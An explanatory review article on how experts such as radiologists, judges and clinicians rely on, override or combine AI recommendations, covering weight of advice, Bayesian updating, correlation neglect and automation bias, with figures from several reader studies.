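# How experts accept, override or combine AI recommendations with their own judgement

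## Expert judgement, AI advice and the measurement of reliance

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees the output of an artificial-intelligence (AI) system before deciding a case. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspected tumour, a judge sets bail with a computed risk score in the file, or a recruiter reads applications in the order a program ranked them. The person makes the final decision and is usually responsible for the result. Researchers study what makes such experts follow the output, reject it or combine it with their own judgement, and whether their decisions improve.

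In the basic sequence, the expert meets a case, forms a first view, sees the system's recommendation and makes a final decision. Psychologists first studied this sequence with human advisers and called it the judge–advisor system, where the "judge" is whoever decides. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. Integration means the expert reaches the final decision by relating the recommendation to their own evidence, whether or not the two end up agreeing. A workplace has a hybrid decision process when the expert and the AI both contribute to decisions, by fixed rule or by habit.

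Some systems show their output alongside the case, so the expert may never form a separate first view. Most experiments avoid this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 asked for a decision before showing the AI's advice, while 4 showed the advice and case together (some did both). They also found that 20 of the 22 used lay people or online crowd workers, so a good part of what researchers believe about experts comes from people who were not experts in the task.

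A prediction states a probability or an estimate, whereas a recommendation proposes a decision. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) describes how someone gets from one to the other by weighing the costs and benefits of each action, given the estimate, and picking the best action. For example, whether a 25% chance that a defendant will reoffend if released supports detention depends on how bad a new offence is compared with detaining someone who would not have reoffended. Detention is the better choice above a 20% risk if the offence is four times as bad, and above a 50% risk if the two are equally bad. A judge can therefore accept the estimate but override the recommendation because they weigh the two errors differently from the people who set the threshold.

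Trust is also distinct from reliance. Trust is the expert's attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, the degree to which the final decision follows the recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as involving a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as concerning whether people act on that party's advice. A nurse may distrust a program and follow it anyway because the ward's protocol demands it. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) cite several experiments in which people's answers about a decision aid matched poorly with their use of it, which one team named the "trust reliance paradox". Researchers use the terms loosely, however, and Love and colleagues themselves call the shift towards a recommendation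 a measure of trust. Perceived usefulness, the user's belief that the system improves their work, is also self-reported and can also differ from what people do.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The comparison between experts and formulas is older than AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which examined whether trained clinicians or simple statistical rules forecast human behaviour more accurately from the same data. His earliest example, as Recht retells it, came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 scored parole candidates in Illinois on 21 yes-or-no factors and added up the points. Burgess compared these totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Among the men predicted to succeed, 86% of those identified by Burgess's method kept their parole, compared with 85% and 80% of those identified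 by the two psychiatrists. Among the predicted violators, 51% of those identified by his method did violate, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method classified every man. Later, larger reviews found the same pattern. Across 136 predictions, William Grove and colleagues (2000) found that the mechanical rule was at least about five percentage points better in 46%, the two were roughly level in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Across 48 predictions, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that the statistical method was better in 52%, the two were level in 38%, and the clinicians were better in 10%.

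Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from the way Meehl scored predictions. Suppose all cases with identical recorded data are grouped together, and the outcome occurred in a share *q* of them. A forecaster who uses only the recorded data has to give every case in the group the same prediction *p*, so the average score depends only on *p* and *q*. If the penalty is squared error, the best *p* is *q*. Anyone who counts past cases carefully comes close to *q*, provided that the future resembles the past, and a clinician with the same data can at best equal that. The argument requires a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. It also requires both sides to have the same information. Meehl's own counter-example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just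 broken his leg. An observer who sees the plaster cast will lower the forecast to nearly zero, while a forecast based on the statistical table will stay at 90%. Private information consists of facts like this, which the expert can see but the system lacks. Meehl allowed for such facts, but insisted on counting how often the clinician's exceptions turned out right.

### The four outcomes

Meehl compared the expert's judgement with the rule's. An expert who sees the rule's answer while deciding can do better or worse than either alone, depending on whether the recommendation is right and whether the expert follows it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental figures for all four combinations. In the experiment, 240 adults with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. An AI gave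 its verdict on each car, and the experimenters chose the cars so that it was right on exactly 75% of them.

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | 54.2% of decisions | 15.3% (over-reliance) |
| Person overrides it | 20.8% (under-reliance) | 9.7% |

Over-reliance means following wrong recommendations, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. The participants were more prone to over-reliance: they followed 61% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 28% of the right ones. The table still shows more cases of under-reliance because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. The participants reached the correct verdict in 63.9% of decisions, and would have reached 75% by always agreeing with the AI. They therefore fell well short of complementarity, in which expert and AI together do better than either alone.

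Automation bias and algorithm aversion are possible causes of over-reliance and under-reliance respectively, though researchers sometimes use the terms for the errors themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation when nothing in the case contradicts it has not shown this bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. To demonstrate it, an experimenter also has to present the same advice as coming from a person, since a high rate of override might only mean that people discount all advice.

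Scoring these outcomes by hindsight can count a sensible decision as a mistake. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100, and a doctor with no better information follows it on one of the five occasions when it is wrong. By the usual definition the doctor has over-relied, though following the system was the sensible choice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare this with how often an ideal decision-maker would choose the AI's answer, given the same case and both answers. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than this ideal, and under-reliance means following it less often.

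Their definition also identifies an error that a rate of reliance cannot capture. Imagine 100 disagreements between an expert and an AI on a yes-or-no question. The AI is right in 80, and each case contains enough evidence to tell which side is right. The ideal reader follows the AI in those 80 cases and is right every time. An expert who also follows it 80 times, but picks the cases at random, will be right in about 68. Both rely on the AI equally often, but the expert sometimes follows it when it is wrong and rejects it when it is right. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall discrimination loss and separate it from the loss caused by relying on the AI too much or too little. The calculation requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer and an estimate of what the ideal reader could have known. Most experimenters instead judge reliance by whether the AI turned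 out to be right.

### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, reliance can take any value between none and full, and researchers express it as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the initial estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

An expert who first says 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of the 20 units, so the weight of advice is 10/20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means the expert adopted it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.32 when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Equal weighting is the reasonable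 way to combine two equally good, independent estimates, so people generally give their own judgement too much credit.

The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, and it can give misleading values when the two are close. If the expert's first estimate is 40, the advice is 41 and the final answer is 43, the weight is 3; if the final answer is 38, the weight is −2. Neither number meaningfully describes the expert's attitude to the advice. Experimenters adjust for this by hand. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for example, includes one version of the analysis that keeps only rounds in which the advice and first estimate were at least five units apart, and limits all ratios to the range 0 to 1. This makes the averages steadier but hides cases in which people really did move away from the advice.

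Love and colleagues point out that a mean weight of 0.3, which is typical of this literature, could come from a person who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice or from one who ignores it seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick plotted the individual values from their own experiments and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. The distribution matters more than the mean because an expert who blends advice with their own judgement needs quite different help from one who switches between obeying and ignoring it.

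When the choice is between categories, such as diagnoses, people cannot move partway towards the advice, so the measure only counts who switched. A weight also does not measure accuracy. In the example above, the move from 40 to 50 was an improvement if the true value was 55 and a mistake if it was 35.

### A reader study of ear disease

A study from a hospital in Seoul applies the four outcomes to clinicians, and it is one of the few that report enough counts for a reader to check the arithmetic. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked three otology professors, five senior residents and five junior residents to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. The main question was whether each image showed chronic otitis media (a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind it) or neither. Each clinician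 read all the images unaided, then read them again three months later, in a new order, with the AI's diagnosis alongside. They saw only its label, with no confidence score, heat map or explanation. This makes the study a clear case of opacity, the user's practical inability to know why the system gave this result in this case. The AI alone was right on 95 of the 100 images.

Thirteen clinicians each assessed 100 images, making 1,300 assessments. Yi and colleagues looked at those in which the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, and counted the AI's recommendation as accepted if the clinician's second diagnosis matched it.

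| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 300 | 500 | 500 | 1,300 |
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Recommendation accepted | 50 | 157 | 188 | 395 |
| – final diagnosis correct | 48 | 152 | 179 | 379 |
| Recommendation rejected | 26 | 30 | 48 | 104 |
| – final diagnosis correct | 11 | 14 | 8 | 33 |
| Accuracy unaided | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% | 64.1% |
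| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% | 90.1% |

The clinicians rejected the AI's advice 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in 33 of those cases and wrong in 71. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the 71, because there were three possible diagnoses rather than two. For example, if the ear has fluid in it, the AI could label it a perforation and the clinician could choose the third diagnosis. In 14 of the rejections, the clinician's final diagnosis was neither their own first one nor the AI's.

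The published counts limit how often this double error can have happened. The AI was wrong on 5 images, and 13 clinicians read each of them, which gives 65 readings with a wrong recommendation. In 16 of these, the clinician accepted the recommendation and gave a wrong diagnosis. In another 33, the clinician rejected it and gave a correct diagnosis, which is possible only if the AI was wrong. That leaves at most 16 readings in which the clinician rejected a wrong recommendation and still gave a wrong diagnosis. Yi and colleagues also report how many diagnoses changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong between the sessions, and these figures narrow the range to between 2 and 7. The AI was therefore right in 64 to 69 of the 71 cases. Assuming that it was right in all 71 would have been nearly correct, because the system was very accurate and the list of diagnoses was short. The same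 assumption could be badly wrong for a weaker system with twenty possible diagnoses.

When clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer about 85% of the time if the AI was right and about 30% of the time if it was wrong. This large gap suggests that these clinicians could often tell a good recommendation from a bad one without any explanation on the screen. The overall acceptance rate of 79% does not show this difference. Even so, every group scored below the 95% that the AI achieved alone, and the clinicians would have done better on these images by accepting every recommendation.

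The study's design weakens these numbers somewhat. No group of clinicians read the images twice without the AI, so its influence cannot be separated from the effects of three months' further practice or a change of mood. At the second reading, clinicians changed 33 correct diagnoses that already matched the AI's to wrong ones. The AI's label can hardly have caused these changes, which Yi and colleagues attribute to the readers' own variability. Some of the 395 "acceptances" presumably have the same origin. The images were also easier than those seen in a clinic, because the team kept only those on which two otologists had independently agreed, and that agreement was the only standard for a correct diagnosis.

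### Why acceptance rates mislead

Counting how often experts' final decisions match the AI's can overstate reliance, because competent parties who look at the same case often agree without influencing each other. In the study by Yi and colleagues, almost nine in ten final diagnoses matched the AI's, but 801 of the 1,300 first diagnoses (62%) had matched them three months before anyone saw the AI's labels. If an expert and an AI are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and judge independently, they agree in 82% of cases, so the expert would show an "acceptance rate" of 82% without seeing the AI's answers.

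The same thing happens on a wider range of tasks. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin cancer and colonoscopy to fake videos and rearrest. People's first answers differed from the AI's advice in only about a third of cases. When they differed and the AI was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. If nobody abandoned an answer that the AI shared, roughly three quarters of all final answers matched the AI's, even though people switched to its answer in under a third of the disagreements. The 34% is also far below the 85% in the ear study. The two studies differ in many ways, including that the Seoul clinicians had three months to forget their first answer and little reason to defend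 it.

For this reason *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) rules out inferring reliance from cases in which the first view and the advice coincide, and the definition by Guo and colleagues also excludes them. The remaining cases yield two separate measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to a correct recommendation after a wrong first answer, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer against a wrong recommendation. Both require a recorded first view. Mishra and colleagues showed the AI's verdict together with the car, so an unknown share of the participants who seemed to follow the AI would have reached the same verdict without it. Numerical estimates raise the same problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final figure close to the model's may come from a large revision or from a first guess that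 was already close.

Leaving out the cases of agreement misses some of the AI's influence, because a recommendation can change what an expert does without changing the answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion look less closely at its reasoning. A doctor whose suspicion is confirmed by the AI may skip a test they would otherwise have ordered, and none of the measures above would detect this. Records from outside the laboratory contain even less information. A hospital archive that holds the software's output and the signed report does not include the expert's initial judgement, and a hiring file usually lacks the correct answer as well, since nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

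## How an expert weighs a recommendation against their own judgement

A doctor who moves halfway towards an AI's estimate may have moved too far or not far enough, depending on how much the AI's output adds to what the doctor already knew. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the correct size of the move, and researchers use it as the benchmark for real experts. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

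posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the expert's evidence × likelihood ratio of the AI's output, given that evidence

The prior odds are the odds that the condition is present before anyone has examined the case, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A likelihood ratio is how many times as often a piece of evidence turns up when the condition is present as when the condition is absent.

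Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have a disease, a prior of 10%. A doctor looks for a shadow on the scan, which appears in 60% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 3. The shadow appears in 60 ill patients and 180 healthy ones, so a patient with the shadow has a 25% chance of being ill. An AI flags 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. If the AI uses evidence unrelated to the shadow, such as a blood test, it will flag 36 of the 60 ill patients with the shadow and 18 of the 180 healthy ones. A patient with both the shadow and the AI's flag then has a 36 in 54, or 67%, chance of being ill.

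Now suppose the AI reads the same scan and its flags depend partly on the same shadow. Among patients with the shadow, it flags 80% of the ill and 40% of the healthy. Its overall rates can still be 60% and 10%, because it rarely flags anyone without the shadow. But for a doctor who has already seen the shadow, the flag has a ratio of only 2. The AI flags 48 ill patients and 72 healthy ones, so a flagged patient has a 40% chance of being ill. A doctor who still multiplies the odds by 6 counts the shadow twice and arrives at 67%.

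The other common error is to give the AI too little weight. Researchers usually model this by shrinking the logarithm of the AI's likelihood ratio. Halving the logarithm turns a ratio of 6 into about 2.4, so a doctor whose evidence is independent of the AI's will estimate 45% when the right answer is 67%. The two errors can also offset each other and so go unnoticed. A doctor who counts the shadow twice but gives the AI half its proper weight will also estimate 45%, which happens to be close to the correct 40%.

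### Overlap and correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive result raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent positive results raise it to 83.1%. If the AI had merely repeated the doctor's reading, the probability would stay at 6.5%, but a doctor who took the agreement as independent confirmation might start treatment.

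Their model generalises the example to numerical estimates. A large pool of small, independent cues carries information about the quantity in question. The expert averages the cues they can see, the AI averages the ones it has, and the overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's cues that the expert already has. Each source has a precision τ (the inverse of its variance), which grows with the number of cues. The expert in the model knows how precise each source is but wrongly treats the two as independent. The expected squared errors are then:

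expert alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

expert with AI: 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ₀, τ_H and τ_A are the precisions of the prior, the expert's evidence and the AI's evidence. The first part of the last formula is the error the expert would make if the sources really were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap.

Amin and colleagues distinguish four regimes. With the AI, the expert does better than alone under augmentation and worse under impairment. Automation is best when the AI alone has the smallest error, and complementarity holds when the assisted expert beats both the AI and the unaided expert. As the AI becomes more precise, the best arrangement changes, and the order of these changes depends on the overlap. The table gives the order when the prior and the expert's evidence are equally precise.

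| Share of the AI's cues that the expert already has | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Expert with AI, then AI alone |
| Between 1/2 and 3/4 | Expert alone, then expert with AI, then AI alone |
| Above 3/4 | Expert alone, then AI alone |

If the overlap is two thirds and the prior and the expert's evidence both have a precision of 1, the unaided expert's expected error is 0.50. Assistance from an AI half as precise as the expert raises this error to 0.507. An equally precise AI lowers it to 0.48, below the AI's own error of 0.50. An AI one and a half times as precise as the expert lowers it to 0.45, but the AI alone has an error of 0.40.

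An expert who followed Bayes' rule would never do worse by seeing the AI's output, since they could always ignore it. In this model, impairment and the eventual advantage of automation therefore come entirely from the expert's mistake. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually have the advantage if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This depends on the overlap staying constant as the AI improves, which they derive by assuming that the AI draws at random from a fixed pool of accessible information. Access to patients' notes or a new kind of sensor would change that pool. The pool must also be large enough for the AI to reach the threshold. They leave measuring λ in real professions to future work.

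The inputs are not a safe guide to how much an expert's information overlaps with an algorithm's. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared radiologists with several algorithms on chest X-rays. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it found no significant difference overall, but in one subset with 29.6% of the patients, the radiologists did better than every algorithm. The algorithms' confidence intervals are unreliable in that subset because their own predictions determined which patients went into it. Still, the result suggests that a radiologist and an algorithm can extract different information from the same image.

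### The radiology experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated as a working paper in July 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues looked for both errors in 227 professional radiologists. The AI was CheXpert, an academic image classifier from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of several conditions, so its output is a prediction rather than a recommendation.

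The radiologists assessed patients drawn from 324 past cases at Stanford's hospitals. They always saw the X-ray, and the experimenters varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. For each condition they gave a probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or central chest. Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged judgement of five chest specialists at another hospital, who had seen both the X-ray and the history.

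Measuring how someone revises a belief required the same radiologist's view of the same patient with and without the AI. Most participants (159) saw each patient only once, but 33 at a Vietnamese hospital group assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

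The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks ill patients above healthy ones (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfection), was 0.85. Statistically combining the AI's output with the radiologists' unaided estimates raised the AUC to 0.88, so those estimates contained useful information that the AI's output lacked. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but on average came no closer to the panel's. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's. The AI had no access to the history, so this small effect is a direct measurement of useful information that only the radiologists had.

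The average effect of AI assistance was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. Assistance also helped radiologists who were unsure without it, and harmed the performance of those who were confident that nothing was wrong.

Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If that move is large enough to change the decision, the full correct move would have changed it too. There must be another error, and Agarwal and colleagues tested whether it was correlation neglect, which here means treating the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own as independent. They fitted models in which a radiologist's final log-odds are *b* times the logarithm of the AI's likelihood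 ratio plus *d* times the log-odds of the radiologist's own view. An ideal radiologist would give both weights a value of 1 and use the AI's ratio given their own evidence. The best-fitting model instead used the AI's ratio taken by itself, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists both underweighted the AI and neglected the correlation. In the example of the shadow, someone with these weights would estimate about 38%, which is almost right if the AI had read the same scan but far too low if it had used separate evidence.

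Correlation neglect can even push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition and the AI puts one patient at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is mild evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 1.7. Suppose also that a radiologist has already put the patient at 50%, and that 40% of patients with this pair of estimates have the condition. The radiologist should then lower the estimate to 40%. One who treats the AI as independent will raise it to 63%, and one who also gives the AI a weight of only 0.26 will still raise it, to 53%.

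Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by the effect that full correlation neglect would have on each one. They compared the AI's observed effect with its estimated effect on an ideal Bayesian. Each effect is the change in an assessment's distance from the panel's verdict, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Observed effect of AI | Effect on an ideal Bayesian |
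|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed effects almost cancel when weighted by their shares. The ideal Bayesian would have come about 0.08 closer to the panel on average, a large gain given a typical distance of about 0.22.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This counts against a possibility the team considered, that radiologists revise only upwards, perhaps for fear of liability if they miss something. The pattern of gains and losses held under several other definitions of the correct answer, and paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference. The choice of model is less certain than the treatment effects because the team had not registered that part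 of the analysis in advance.

The ear study by Yi and colleagues seems to contradict this result, since the clinicians in Seoul improved greatly with an AI. The model of correlation neglect could explain both results. The Seoul system was far better than the clinicians using it, and an AI that strong helps even an expert who double-counts, though the AI alone does better still. CheXpert's lead over the radiologists was much smaller. This explanation is only plausible, because the Seoul study had no control group.

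Records from practice cannot show how much weight experts give a recommendation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a field study of software that detects pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), reports that radiologists agreed with 84.1% of the AI's positive results and 97.2% of its negative ones. But the average radiologist diagnosed an embolism in about 12% of scans, so most of the AI's negative results would have matched the radiologists' diagnoses even if they had ignored the AI.

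One remedy is to train the AI on information the human is not already using, which would make the two sources independent. Alex Moehring, one of the radiology team, suggested this in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, and Amin and colleagues propose the same thing. Another remedy is to stop asking radiologists to combine the sources. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the radiologists behaved, it would be best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Their co-author Pranav Rajpurkar argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol, the Radiological Society of North America reports (RSNA, 2025).

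### Professional forecasters and lay people

Experts generally give advice less weight than lay people do, whether it comes from people or algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) provides the best-known evidence, reporting experiments in which people received identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds attributed to either an algorithm or the average of earlier participants (the true weight was 164). The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. This is the reverse of algorithm aversion, though the participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake.

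Another experiment compared 301 online workers with 70 professionals in US national security. Both groups repeated the photograph task and estimated the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. The lay people again gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advisers. The professionals discounted both heavily, with weights below the usual 0.30 for such experiments. Because they also discounted human advice, their behaviour does not meet the definition of algorithm aversion.

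The professionals seem to have lost accuracy by discounting the advice. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as human, but the lay people forecast better when it was labelled as algorithmic. This is weak evidence about experts in general. Only three events counted towards the accuracy score, and the advice was badly off on one of them. It gave the cyber sanctions a 12% chance, and they happened two days before the deadline, so anyone whose first estimate was higher became less accurate by following it. The professionals were also volunteers from email lists, almost all men, and differed from the online workers in many ways besides expertise.

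A low weight can also be correct. If the adviser has only cues that the expert already has, the right weight is 0, and if the adviser has all the expert's cues and more, it is 1. Logg and colleagues calculated the right weight in a further experiment with 671 participants. For advice from one randomly chosen person, the right weight was about 0.5, and participants gave it 0.24. For advice from an algorithm that drew on 314 people, the right weight was almost 1, and participants gave it 0.34, so they relied on the algorithm more than on the person but also underused it more.

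Later research mostly supports the finding that more experienced experts give AI advice less weight. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Wrong advice more easily misled novices. In the Seoul study, professors accepted 66% of the recommendations that differed from their first diagnosis, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for juniors. Part of that gap is justified, because the professors were more accurate unaided and so had fewer errors for the AI to correct.

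It is more doubtful whether experience determines who benefits. In the radiology experiment, 48% of participants improved with AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a reanalysis by Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who improved.

### Confidence in the first view

An expert who is sure of their first view should usually change it less than one who is unsure, even if both give the AI's recommendation full weight. For example, if the recommendation is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, a doctor who starts at a probability of 50% should move to 86%, while one who starts at 2% should move only to 11%.

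This method fails when the doctor's confidence is unjustified. Suppose 10% of the patients to whom this doctor gives a 2% chance of illness turn out to be ill. The right estimate after seeing the AI's output is then 40%. A doctor who says 11% has multiplied the odds by the right ratio but started from too low an estimate, and will seem to have ignored the AI.

The radiology team's later work suggests that this is a large part of the problem. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave too little weight to AI predictions, more because they overrated the precision of their own information than because they underrated the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy the researchers calculated was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain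 ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction, however, added almost nothing to what selective automation achieved on its own. The August 2026 revision retains the finding that people give AI predictions too little weight.

Overconfidence does not explain everything the radiologists did. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected each radiologist's probabilities for miscalibration, the same pattern of gains and losses remained. But a second reanalysis of their data, which they cite, by Daniel Martin (2026), found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI.

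Logg and colleagues also found that people favour their own judgement over other people's. When a bonus depended on the choice, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. On average, participants rated the algorithm's estimate as more likely to be accurate than their own, so some who kept their own answer may have thought it was worse.

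Confidence can also make an expert less willing to take advice over time. Wolczynski and colleagues asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser and never told them who had been right. Participants who rated their own financial expertise highly accepted less advice as the series went on, although the advice was always sound. When the AI gave no advice on some decisions, these participants accepted more of the advice they did receive, while those who rated themselves low tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly reconciling advice with an existing view, which self-described experts don't have to do when the AI gives no advice. The experimenters chose at random which decisions came without advice, so better advice cannot explain the increase.

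## Why experts accept wrong recommendations

Experts who give an AI too little weight on average can still follow it when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice despite having information against it, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a radiologist makes an error of commission by reporting a tumour because software marked harmless tissue, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software marked nothing. The error of commission is easier to catch because the mark shows the radiologist where to look again.

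Experts may accept a wrong recommendation because they search a case less thoroughly once the system has given an answer, interpret ambiguous evidence in light of that answer, or begin to doubt a correct first judgement. Some may agree because an override would be harder to defend in court. Experts are less likely to correct these errors when checking the recommendation takes a lot of work.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

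The best-known experiment on errors of commission is in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which guides what happens to the patient next. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the experimenters had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the system some credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

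| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 misleading images, an inexperienced reader was typically right two or three times and a very experienced one five or six times. Experience helped, but five readers are too few to tell by how much. The gap between the columns is larger than the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the first column. The study compared good advice with bad advice, so it provides little evidence of how the radiologists would have done with no advice.

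In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. If the inexperienced readers' accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice stayed the same, they would be right on 62% of all images with a system that erred 30% of the time, and on 77% with one that erred 5% of the time. But radiologists who see fewer errors have less reason to be on guard, and so might accept a larger share of them. On the other hand, they have more reason to be careful with real patients than with a test set. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can be susceptible to wrong advice, but it does not show how often such advice would mislead them at work.

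Some evidence comes from a system used in practice. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Readers are more likely to accept a wrong recommendation when an image is ambiguous. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks. The AI wrongly marked some normal variations, such as a funnel-shaped widening where one artery branches off another, which can look like an aneurysm (a bulge in the artery wall). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but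 in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. Even the very experienced readers had doubts about a third of these scans, so the scans were ambiguous even without the AI's marks.

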